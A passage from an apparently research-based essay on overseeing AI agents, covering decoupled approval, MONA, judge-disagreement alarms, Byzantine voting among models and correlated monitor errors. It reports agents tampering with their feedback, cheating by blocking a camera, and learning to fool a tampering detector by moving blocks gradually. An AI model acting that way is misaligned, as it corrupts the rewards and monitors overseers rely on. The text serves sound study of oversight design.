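### An early test of decoupled feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, their agent chose two actions independently, carried out one and received a rating of the other.

Suppose gathering apples deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent receives ratings of its own actions, tampering gets 10 and gathering gets 1. With decoupling, the action being rated may differ from the one the agent takes. If the agent tampers, the rating is 11 for gathering and 10 for tampering. If it doesn't, the ratings are 1 and 0. Gathering rates one point higher whether or not the agent tampers, so on average the training favours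 gathering.

This guarantee holds only if tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. The researchers consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, an action might raise only its own rating.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the positions of movable blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could falsify it by pushing them. An agent with standard training tampered in 78% of episodes. When the researchers rated each action on its overall merit and trained the agent to maximise only that immediate rating, the figure fell to 18% with one algorithm and 26% with another. Decoupling reduced these to 6% and 12%. An agent trained on the true rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the accidental rate is probably close to 6%. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore came from the step-by-step ratings, and decoupling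 removed much of the remaining tampering.

The researchers also used a trained detector to penalise tampering. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A detector's accuracy on past behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work once an agent has trained against it.

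*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, which trains an agent on immediate rewards plus an overseer's prediction of how useful each action will be. The overseer makes this prediction without seeing what the action led to, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare over several steps to fool a later check. The agent can still fool the overseer with a single action. The researchers didn't recommend the method for systems at the time, because it can reduce performance and they thought the risks were still limited.

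In one of their simulations, an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with exact approval ratings. When Heath replaced the exact ratings with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best version also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact ratings. These were short pilot runs, and an agent that has barely learned the task has probably had little chance to learn to cheat at it. The results are therefore little evidence of whether learned ratings would be safe after full training.

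### Alarms for judge models

An overseer may have no correct answers to check judge models' verdicts against. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) shows that counts of how often each judge gives each verdict can still prove that at least one judge is unreliable.

For example, suppose two judges assess the same ten pieces of work. The first passes eight and the second passes two. The overseer requires each judge to be right about more than half of the good work and more than half of the bad work.

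The first judge marked only two pieces as bad, so it can meet the requirement only if at most three are bad. The second judge marked only two as good, so it can meet the requirement only if at most three are good. Both conditions can't hold because there are ten pieces, so at least one judge falls short. The overseer can't tell which, since either judge could be completely right.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to more than two verdicts and describes its alarms as having no false positives. A program considers every possible set of correct answers and raises the alarm only if no set would let all the judges meet the requirement. The real answers are one of those sets, so an alarm means at least one judge has failed the requirement.

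Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, applies this to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders decide which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. One grader is GPT-4, and the other is the combined vote of the benchmark's human authors. The paper reports that their verdicts would set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%. However, the published counts don't support that figure, because at least one set of correct answers lets both graders do much better:

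| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts by the benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Verdicts by GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Possible correct answers | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Of these, the authors could have got right | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Of these, GPT-4 could have got right | 4 | 15 | 3 |

Here both graders are correct on at least two-thirds of the cases in every category. No other set of answers gives a higher minimum, so the counts justify an alarm only if the overseer requires accuracy above about 67% in every category.

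An alarm set at 50% would have been correct here, but the counts alone don't prove that. GPT-4 matched the majority view of human experts on only 14% of the ties, and the authors matched it on only 25% of the cases where the first answer was better. The logic rules out false positives, but a mistake in the calculation can still produce a false alarm.

Judges that agree with each other trigger no alarm, however wrong they are. If two judges pass the same eight pieces of work out of ten, the counts can't rule out that both are right about all ten. This is a serious limitation because AI judges often make the same mistakes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) warns.

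Totals can also hide complete disagreement. Suppose two judges each pass five pieces out of ten, but never the same one. Their totals are identical, so the simple alarm doesn't go off. Yet on every piece one of the two is wrong, so at most one of them can be right more than half the time. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a version of the alarm that compares verdicts piece by piece and can detect this.

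An overseer who already knows some of the correct verdicts can detect when judges agree on a wrong one. Suppose the overseer has planted faults in five of ten pieces of work, and both judges pass the same eight. Each judge failed only two pieces, so each missed at least three of the five faulty ones. The overseer then knows that both judges are unreliable, even though they agree.

### Why isolation needs an assumption

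None of these methods identifies a false signal without an assumption about which signals can be false. Secure state estimation assumes a limit on the number of false sensors, and decoupled feedback assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states. The judge alarms need no such limit, but they can't identify which judge is at fault.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the need for an assumption. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), which studies learning from an expert whose recorded actions may be wrong, gives a simple example that can be adapted to an agent's log. If the log shows the agent following a rule in 80% of runs, perhaps the agent always follows the rule and 20% of the entries are false, or perhaps every entry is true and the agent breaks the rule in 20% of runs. Both explanations predict the same log, however long it gets.

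Knowing how much of the data may be false narrows the range of possible answers but doesn't give an exact one. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves a limit of this kind with two learning problems that have different true rewards but look identical once a fixed share of the observations is corrupt. Suppose someone may have replaced 10% of an agent's test results, and 90% of the recorded results are passes. The pass rate among the genuine results is about 89% if all the replacements are passes and 100% if they are all failures.

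The overseer therefore has to justify the fault hypothesis with facts from outside the signals, such as who writes each record and who can change it. In the repair case, the disagreement between the log and the server doesn't show which is right. If the agent and its harness cannot write to the server, and the overseer has other reasons to think the server is working, the overseer has good reason to trust the server over the log.

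## Signals that tell different observers different things

The rules for isolating a false signal assumed that it shows every observer the same thing. But an overseer with good reason to trust the server over the log may have a colleague who has read a different log. A fault that may show different things to different observers, including whatever misleads them most, is called a Byzantine fault.

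Suppose the test in the repair case failed. If the harness sends the engineer and a security reviewer the same log, with exit code 0, both have false information, but they agree. If it sends the engineer a log with exit code 0 and the reviewer a log with exit code 1, the engineer may approve the repair while the reviewer blocks it.

Observers can get different readings from the same signal without any dishonesty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a faulty device that puts a borderline voltage on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Even a working source can produce different readings if its value is changing. For example, two people who open a live log a minute apart may see different entries.

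### Why three parties are not enough

In the problem that gave these faults their name, a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor is enough to make this impossible. Consider what Lieutenant 1 hears in two situations:

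| Situation | From the commander | From Lieutenant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor | "Attack" | "He told me to retreat" |
| The commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat | "Attack" | "He told me to retreat" |

In the first situation Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. The second situation looks the same to him, so he must attack there too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat in the second situation. The commander has ordered him to retreat and Lieutenant 1 reports "attack", which is what he would hear if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were the traitor. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. This is the same kind of argument as the two-worlds proof for sensors.

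Engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed otherwise. Lamport later recalled a former Boeing employee telling him that the company's passenger-plane designers had accounted for the problem since 1986, but that those working on its military aircraft and the space station still did not understand it several years later.

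Adding a fourth party solves the problem when there is only one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority among his own order and the two reported to him. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

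In general, coping with $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ parties. To see why six are too few for two traitors, suppose six generals had a method that worked. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would still work. Three generals would then have coped with one traitor, which is impossible.

Lamport and colleagues show that getting the lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of each other requires as many generals as getting them to agree on an exact time. The method also needs many more messages as the numbers of generals and traitors grow. Passing on one order takes 9 messages in two rounds with four generals and one traitor, but 156 in three rounds with seven generals and two traitors.

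### Assumptions, and what signatures change

Having $3f+1$ parties is enough only if every message arrives unaltered and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. In practice, the last condition requires a deadline and reasonably well synchronised clocks. A failed network connection between two parties counts as one of the $f$ faults.

Signatures make the problem much easier. Suppose nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order without the others noticing. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can show each other their orders. They then know the commander is the traitor, because only he could have signed both orders, and they can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. With signed messages, loyal lieutenants can agree on an order no matter how many traitors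 there are.

But agreeing on an order is easier than finding out a fact. If each general reports what he saw of the enemy and the army follows the majority, signatures ensure that every loyal general counts the same reports. The reports from loyal generals must still outnumber the false ones, which takes at least $2f+1$ generals when $f$ are traitors.

A signature is also reliable only if its key is handled securely. Anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again, so Lamport and colleagues recommend giving each message a sequence number. A signed log of an agent's run should likewise identify the run, or someone could present the log of last week's successful run as today's.

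### Combining readings that are ranges

Overseers often have estimates rather than exact values. Suppose four signals give these ranges for an agent's spending: $8 to $12, $11 to $13, $10 to $12, and $14 to $15. A majority vote doesn't help because no two ranges are the same.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, provides a method. A sound signal's range contains the true value. If at most $f$ of $n$ signals are false, the true value must therefore lie in at least $n-f$ of the ranges. So the overseer keeps every point $x$ for which

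$$\#\{i : x \in I_i\} \ge n - f$$

where $I_i$ is the range from signal $i$, and reports the smallest interval that contains all these points. For the four estimates, the answer depends on how many the overseer thinks could be false:

| Signals that may be false | Ranges that must contain the point | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | No such point, so at least one signal is false |
| 1 | 3 | [11, 12] |
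| 2 | 2 | [10, 12] |
| 3 | 1 | [8, 15] |

With $f=1$, the agent has spent between $11 and $12. The signal with range [14, 15] doesn't overlap this interval, so it must be the false one. The method can therefore identify a false signal as well as tolerate one, though it won't always find every false signal. The last result, [8, 15], shows a small drawback of reporting a single interval, because it includes amounts between $13 and $14, which none of the four signals supports.

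Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gives a computer-checked proof that the result always contains the true value if no more than $f$ signals are false. How narrow the result is depends on $f$:

- If fewer than half of the signals may be false, the result is no wider than at least one of the original ranges. That range could belong to a false signal, however, and be uselessly wide.
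- If fewer than a third may be false, the result is no wider than at least one sound signal's range.
- If half or more may be false, the result can be wider than every range. For example, if two signals give [10, 12] and two give [90, 92], an overseer who allows for two false signals gets [10, 92].

The one-third condition in this list concerns the width of one observer's answer, so it is a different result from the $3f+1$ bound for agreement among several observers.

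Marzullo's interval can also jump when one range shifts slightly. Suppose the ranges are [8, 12], [10, 14], [11, 14] and [14.1, 16.1], and one may be false. The result is [11, 12]. If the last range moves down by 0.2, it overlaps the second and third, and the result becomes [11, 14]. Rushby therefore generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the second-largest lower limit and the second-smallest upper limit when $f=1$. It gives [11, 14] both before and after the shift. This is less precise than Marzullo's result before the shift, but a tiny change in one signal can't reverse a decision.

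### When two observers receive different ranges

The discussion so far assumes one overseer. Now suppose the fourth signal gives [14, 15] to one overseer and [9, 10.5] to another, while the other three signals give both overseers the same ranges. With $f=1$, Marzullo's method gives the first overseer [11, 12] and the second [10, 12]. Both intervals contain the true value, but they differ.

Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, use "accuracy" for how close a result is to the truth and "precision" for how closely the observers' results match. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which dates from 1996, is designed to improve precision. Every observer exchanges readings with all the others, keeps the regions that at least $n-f$ ranges cover, and then calculates a single estimate as well as an interval:

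$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, m_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

Here $m_l$ is the midpoint of region $l$ and $w_l$ is the number of ranges that cover it. The first overseer has one region, [11, 12], and gets an estimate of $11.50. The second has two, [10, 10.5] and [11, 12], each covered by three ranges, so its estimate is the average of 10.25 and 11.5, or about $10.88.

Ao and colleagues, who include Brooks and Iyengar, prove a limit on how far apart such estimates can be. With four signals, one of them false, the limit is 70% of the width of the region that at least two sound signals cover. Here that region is [10, 12], so the estimates can differ by at most $1.40. Repeating the exchange can bring them closer together. The algorithm works only if fewer than a third of the participants are false. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that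 the algorithm and Marzullo's method both performed well up to about that share.

Close estimates may not be enough for oversight, because many decisions are yes or no. If the agent's spending limit is $11, the first overseer will stop it and the second will let it continue. They would do better to agree on which readings they will both use before either calculates anything.

### Which bound applies to an overseer

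The problem is easier when a single overseer receives every signal directly. A false signal might have shown someone else a different reading, but only the overseer's reading affects the decision. The rule for copies therefore applies, and $2f+1$ sources are enough when at most $f$ can be false. For example, three separate counts of the failed tests are enough when at most one can be false.

Conflicting signals are a harder problem when several overseers have to act together. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two companies' databases, and each company has an overseer who can stop its half of the transfer. If only one half stops, records will be lost. The harness tells one overseer that the latest integrity check passed and tells the other that it failed. When they compare reports, the first overseer can't tell whether the harness sent conflicting reports or the second overseer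 is misstating what it received. This is the case of the commander and two lieutenants in "The Byzantine Generals Problem". No rule can guarantee both that honest overseers make the same decision and that they act on the harness's report when the harness is honest. Adding a third overseer makes this possible, provided that at most one of the four parties gives false reports.

The overseers are among the parties that may be false, since an intruder might control one of their accounts. If the two could trust each other completely, they could compare reports and stop the transfer whenever the reports differed. The $3f+1$ bound is therefore too pessimistic for a small team whose members trust each other and can talk directly.

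It also stops applying if all the overseers can prove they have the same copy. The harness could sign each report, so that two conflicting reports would be evidence against it. Or it could publish a hash of its log publicly, and each overseer could check their copy against that hash. This is usually easier than recruiting more overseers, but whoever hosts the hash must not be able to show different people different versions of it. A shared web page isn't enough, because it may change between visits or display different content to different users.

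Once the overseers all have the same copy of the log, they still have to find out whether it is true. This is the same problem a single overseer faces, and solving it requires $2f+1$ sources for the facts recorded there.

### A proposal to have AI models vote

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, April 2025) proposes applying these ideas to the AI models themselves. A system would run $3f+1$ models in isolation from each other, give them all the same input, and act only on an output that enough of them support. The models should differ in design, training data and supplier so that they don't all fail in the same way.

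Users can get around a model's refusals, mathematical verification doesn't scale to large models, and a model may only appear to share its developer's aims. deVadoss and Artzt therefore assume that any single model can fail and try to make the whole system safe anyway. If four models vote on each action and three must approve it, any two approving groups share at least two models. If only one model is faulty, at least one of the shared models is sound and won't have voted for two conflicting actions, so the system can't approve both.

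They argue that this gives strong assurances that no single deceptive model can easily steer the system into an unsafe state. They support this with analogies and imagined uses, including self-driving cars, chatbots and drone swarms, but report no experiments. Their main precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four computers ran in step and voted out any that disagreed.

Disagreement between AI models is weaker evidence of a fault than disagreement between flight computers. Majority voting works for flight computers because, as Lamport and colleagues point out, all non-faulty processors produce the same output from the same input, so a disagreement reveals a fault. Two non-faulty AI models can recommend different repairs to the same program, so their disagreement may not indicate a fault. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a few comparable choices, such as "brake" or "continue".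 This is reasonable for a car but leaves out much of what matters in a code review.

The proposal also specifies more models than some of its designs need. In the car, a central controller collects the votes. If the controller is reliable and every model receives the same input, the controller faces the same problem as a single overseer, and three models are enough to tolerate one faulty model. Four are necessary when the models have to reach agreement among themselves without a trusted vote counter. The difference matters because even four models require four times as much computation as one.

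### Agreement is not truth

The most serious objection is that these protocols ensure agreement, but the value agreed on can be false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged in 1982 that their solution guarantees only that all processors use the same input value, which may be meaningless if the input device is faulty. They recommended using several separate devices for any important input.

One of the proposal's own examples illustrates the problem. Four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which is right if the object is a bag. But with the same votes, the protocol would work just as well and the car would still drive on if the object were a person.

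deVadoss and Artzt concede that models with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and say that their method should complement work on giving models the right objectives. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, make the objection formal. In their example, several AI validators review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. All of them follow the voting rules and none sends conflicting messages, yet they approve a change that breaks a security boundary. The usual theory has no category for such validators, because it assumes that any participant outside the faulty group judges correctly. This matters all the more because AI judges tend to err together: Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten of them provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

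Language models may also be poor at carrying out the protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4 to 16 agents try to agree on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without disruptive agents ended in valid agreement. Warning the better of the two models that disruptive agents might be present lowered its rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added disruptive agents, most failures occurred because groups ran out of time, and groups rarely agreed on a wrong value. The disruptive agents couldn't send different messages to different recipients, so this was an easier test than the one the generals face.

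These models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably do better. An ordinary program could have solved the task immediately by picking the lowest number. The result is therefore a good reason to have conventional software exchange and count the votes, with the models supplying only their verdicts, but it is not an argument against voting itself.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights each agent's vote by a measure of its confidence and reports good results even when 85.7% of the agents are faulty. This doesn't contradict the $3f+1$ bound, because the bound guarantees agreement against every possible fault, while the experiment covers only the faults the researchers introduced. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, addresses a weakness in designs where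 one agent leads and the rest approve, an option deVadoss and Artzt offer. If several leaders in a row are malicious, each one wastes a round of slow model calls. Jo instead has some agents answer in parallel while others score the answers. Jo found that this tolerated malicious agents and improved the chosen answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has agents filter out unreliable messages as they refine their answers, but it covers only tasks with objectively checkable answers, and whether an agent's conduct was acceptable is often harder to check.

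Before overseers discuss a run, they can compare hashes of the logs they received, which takes seconds and shows whether they have the same record. If the logs are signed, overseers can also prove who sent conflicting versions.

Voting can still help when other models are unlikely to share a faulty model's error, but the threshold should depend on the action. deVadoss and Artzt point out that a majority vote can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. If an agent asks to delete a database, an overseer could require three of four monitors to approve, and also let any one of them pause the request until a person reviews it. If each monitor independently raised a false alarm on 1% of such requests, a person would need to review about 4% of them, which is a small amount of extra work for catching problems that only one monitor notices.

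## Why many monitors may count as one

Requiring several monitors to agree protects an overseer only if the monitors are unlikely to make the same mistake. Aircraft designers make a similar assumption when they install three copies of a sensor, and an accident in 2008 showed how it can fail.

### Two frozen sensors

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure the angle, and its computers use the readings to keep the pilots from stalling the plane.

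On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T took off from Perpignan for checks before the airline returned the plane to its owner. Albright reproduces the findings of the BEA, the French accident investigator. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the plane without covering its angle sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze while the plane was cruising and left them stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, with no warning to the crew. When the pilots later slowed the plane to check the stall protection, the two sensors still showed a normal cruising angle, so the protection never activated. Sensor 3 was working and set off a stall warning, but the pilots lost control. According to the BEA's *Information Sheet I*, all seven people on board died.

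The frozen sensors weren't the only cause. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that the two pilots flying the plane had no specific training for such checks and began this one at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual required at least 10,000.

It seems the computers had also rejected the one working sensor. In *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a pilots' forum discussion, vilas (2015) explains that they discarded the data from sensor 3 because it didn't match the other two. A forum post is weak evidence, but the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigator, describes the same mechanism in a later incident. The computers average the three readings and reject any that is too far from the average. Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4 degrees and the true angle is 10. The average is 6, so the correct reading is off by 4 and the stuck ones by only 2. When two readings match,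 the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it reaches the limit first.

In the later incident, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb, and this time activated the stall protection when the plane wasn't stalling. The nose dropped, the plane descended about 4,000 feet, and the captain then had to keep pulling back on the control stick for almost an hour. The computers rejected sensor 3, and the fault display listed it too. Technicians on the ground first suggested turning off the unit connected to sensor 3 if necessary, which changed nothing. After looking at the readings themselves, they suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew turned off the unit connected to sensor 2, and the plane became controllable again.

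On flight 888T, comparing different kinds of signal did reveal the problem. One computer estimated the plane's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The two weights differed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the BEA found that the crew didn't notice it.

### What a shared cause costs

A common-cause failure occurs when several signals fail together because they depend on the same thing. On flight 888T, the common cause was the rinse, which put water into two sensors.

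Suppose three monitors check an agent's work, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause that makes all three miss the same fault. Each monitor still misses 10% of faults, but the shared cause lets 1% of faults past all three. The remaining misses, 9% of faults per monitor, are independent and add about 0.07%, for a total of about 1.1%.

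In general, if each of $n$ monitors misses a share $p$ of faults, and a share $\beta$ of those misses has a common cause, all of them miss approximately

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

The second term shrinks quickly as the overseer adds monitors, but the first doesn't depend on $n$ at all:

| Monitors | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
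| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

Adding more monitors of the same kind after the third barely lowers the combined miss rate. Halving each of the three monitors' miss rates would lower the combined rate to about 0.5%, as long as the common cause still accounted for a tenth of each monitor's misses. Removing nine-tenths of the common cause would lower it to about 0.2%.

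### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

Having different people build each monitor may not stop the monitors from failing together. Software engineers tried the same approach with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with independently written programs. As He and Yu recount, the experiment showed that separately produced versions can fail together.

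This can happen even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and on the other 10% each program has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each program then fails on 5% of all inputs. If all inputs were equally hard, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of them. Here they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of the total, which is ten times as many. Three programs all fail on 1.25% of inputs, a hundred times as many as if all inputs were equally hard.

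If $\theta$ is the chance that a program fails on a given input, and $p$ is the average of $\theta$ over all inputs, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so the usual calculation is too optimistic whenever difficulty varies, even for authors who work in complete isolation.

A specification can have the same effect. If it leaves out what the program should do when the clocks go back, every team has to guess, and many will probably guess the same thing. In the repair case, three judge models might all overlook a weakened test because their instructions were only to check whether the tests pass, and changing the models would not fix those instructions.

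### Correlated errors among language models

Language models have even more in common than separate teams of programmers, since their developers often use overlapping training data and similar methods. To measure how much this matters, researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers, because two models that are each right 95% of the time will usually agree simply by both being right.

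*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The study covers 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, all tested on multiple-choice questions, and 20 models that assessed 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. It found that the models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models.

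That last finding is a problem for an overseer who plans to improve a panel by upgrading each member. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of faults, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, so that all three miss the same 1.1% of faults. An upgrade halves each monitor's miss rate to 5% but raises the common share to 40%. All three then miss the same 2.0% of faults, nearly twice as many as before. These numbers are invented, and an upgrade could just as well help, but only a test of the whole panel would show which.

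Other studies express correlation as an effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judge models on 1,000 items. That gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 effective judges. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

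The overlap in the judges' errors was more worrying than the average. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Much of this overlap is explained by a shared tendency to overuse the label "contradiction", which accounted for 51% of the confusions on those items but was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

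Using different models as monitors helps, but less than one might expect, and an overseer still can't treat their results as independent. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, predicted before their experiment that judges from the same model family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors than others. Across their data, neither characteristic was enough to explain the shared errors. One dataset showed a clear difference between families, but its ten judges were still worth only 3.4 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

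The effective number can also make a panel look safer than it is. In the earlier example, where three monitors each miss 10% of faults and a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the correlation between any two is only about 0.09. Three such monitors count as 2.5 independent ones, and ten count as 5.5. But 5.5 independent monitors would all miss a fault about 3 times in a million, while these ten would all miss it about 10,000 times in a million. The effective number describes how precise the panel's average vote is, so an overseer who relies on at least one monitor noticing a problem should directly measure how often all of them miss it.

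### Listing what can fail together

To decide which monitors to believe in a particular case, an overseer needs a fault hypothesis as well as statistics about the panel. Common causes are the main reason to write that hypothesis as a list of sets of signals that may be false together, instead of a maximum number of false signals. Distributed computing researchers call such a list a fail-prone system, an idea from Malkhi and Reiter.

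By the two-worlds proof, if each sound signal gives the whole answer, the overseer can always recover the truth only when no two sets on the list together contain every signal. When this condition holds, the overseer can accept any answer whose supporting signals don't all fit inside a single listed set. At least one of those signals must be sound, so the answer is true. The true answer always qualifies, because every sound signal supports it and the sound signals can't all fit inside one listed set. If they did, that set and the set of false signals would together contain every signal.

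The condition explains why no voting rule could have saved the stall protection on flight 888T. Suppose the computers could also calculate the angle of attack from the plane's known weight and other measurements:

| Signals | Sets that may fail together | Do two sets contain every signal? | Can the computers always recover the true angle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sensors | Any one sensor | No | Yes |
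| Three sensors | Any two sensors | Yes | No |
| Three sensors and the calculated angle | Any two sensors, or the calculated angle | No | Yes |
| Three sensors and the calculated angle | All three sensors, or the calculated angle | Yes | No |

In the third row, suppose sensors 1 and 2 show 4 degrees while sensor 3 and the calculation both give 10. A simple vote is tied. But sensors 1 and 2 can fail together, whereas sensor 3 and the calculation cannot, so the answer must be 10. In practice the calculated angle would be less precise than a sensor reading, so the comparison would need some tolerance.

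The calculation helps only if it can't fail along with the sensors. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault diagnosis* (2016) describes a project that used relations between different signals to handle faults in two of three sensors at once, which conventional three-sensor monitoring can't easily do. Its designers assumed that when the angle-of-attack or airspeed sensors fail, the plane's other air data sensors probably become unreliable too, so they didn't let the method use them. An overseer of AI agents should be equally strict and group a fourth check that reads the harness's log with the other checks that read it, even if a different company runs that check.

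### Monitors that follow the rules and are wrong

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) defines an epistemic fault as a wrong verdict from a monitor that follows every voting rule. The classical $3f+1$ bound has no separate allowance for such faults, so the paper adds two error budgets to it.

The first budget, $e$, is the largest number of rule-following monitors expected to approve the same bad action. The second, $u$, is the largest number expected to be of no use when the action is good, because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or give an answer that doesn't match the others. Each budget has a small stated probability of being exceeded. Errors threaten safety when many monitors approve the same bad action, while scattered errors mostly block good actions.

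These definitions limit how many approvals an overseer can require. Suppose there are $n$ monitors, up to $f$ of which may behave arbitrarily, and an action needs $q$ approvals. Then $q$ must be larger than $f + e$ to block bad actions and at most $n - f - u$ to let good actions through. With ten monitors, $f = 1$, $e = 3$ and $u = 2$, the overseer can require five, six or seven approvals. If the monitors start to rely on the same document and $e$ rises to 6, no threshold can do both, because blocking bad actions takes at least eight approvals and a good action is sure of only seven.

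Adding five monitors that read the same document doesn't help if all five can make the same mistake, because $e$ rises to 11 and the overseer then needs 13 approvals but can count on only 12. If the new monitors don't share the mistake, $e$ stays at 6 and any threshold from 8 to 12 works. For this reason, He and Yu give credit for additional monitors only when measurements show that they make large groups of simultaneous errors less likely. Differences in model, prompt or supplier give reason to hope for this but don't prove it.

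Measurements of panels suggest that the budget may have to be very large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If nine monitors all approved the same bad action at that rate, an overseer who wanted $e$ to hold 95% of the time would have to set it at nine, and even unanimous approval would not be enough. The comparison is rough, because labelling text differs from approving actions, and judges who are all wrong may not all give the same wrong answer.

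### Counting causes instead of voters

The budgets don't show where shared errors come from. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) try to find their sources before anything goes wrong. For each possible fault, such as an out-of-date database, they list every reviewer whose information it would affect, and call that group a fault domain. They then ask how few faults could affect enough reviewers to approve an action.

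Suppose five reviewers vote on whether to shut down a server, and three must approve. If three of them read the same usage data, one stale reading can reach all the reviewers needed for approval, so the answer is one, despite the five votes. Other arrangements give different answers:

| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Fewest faults that reach enough reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
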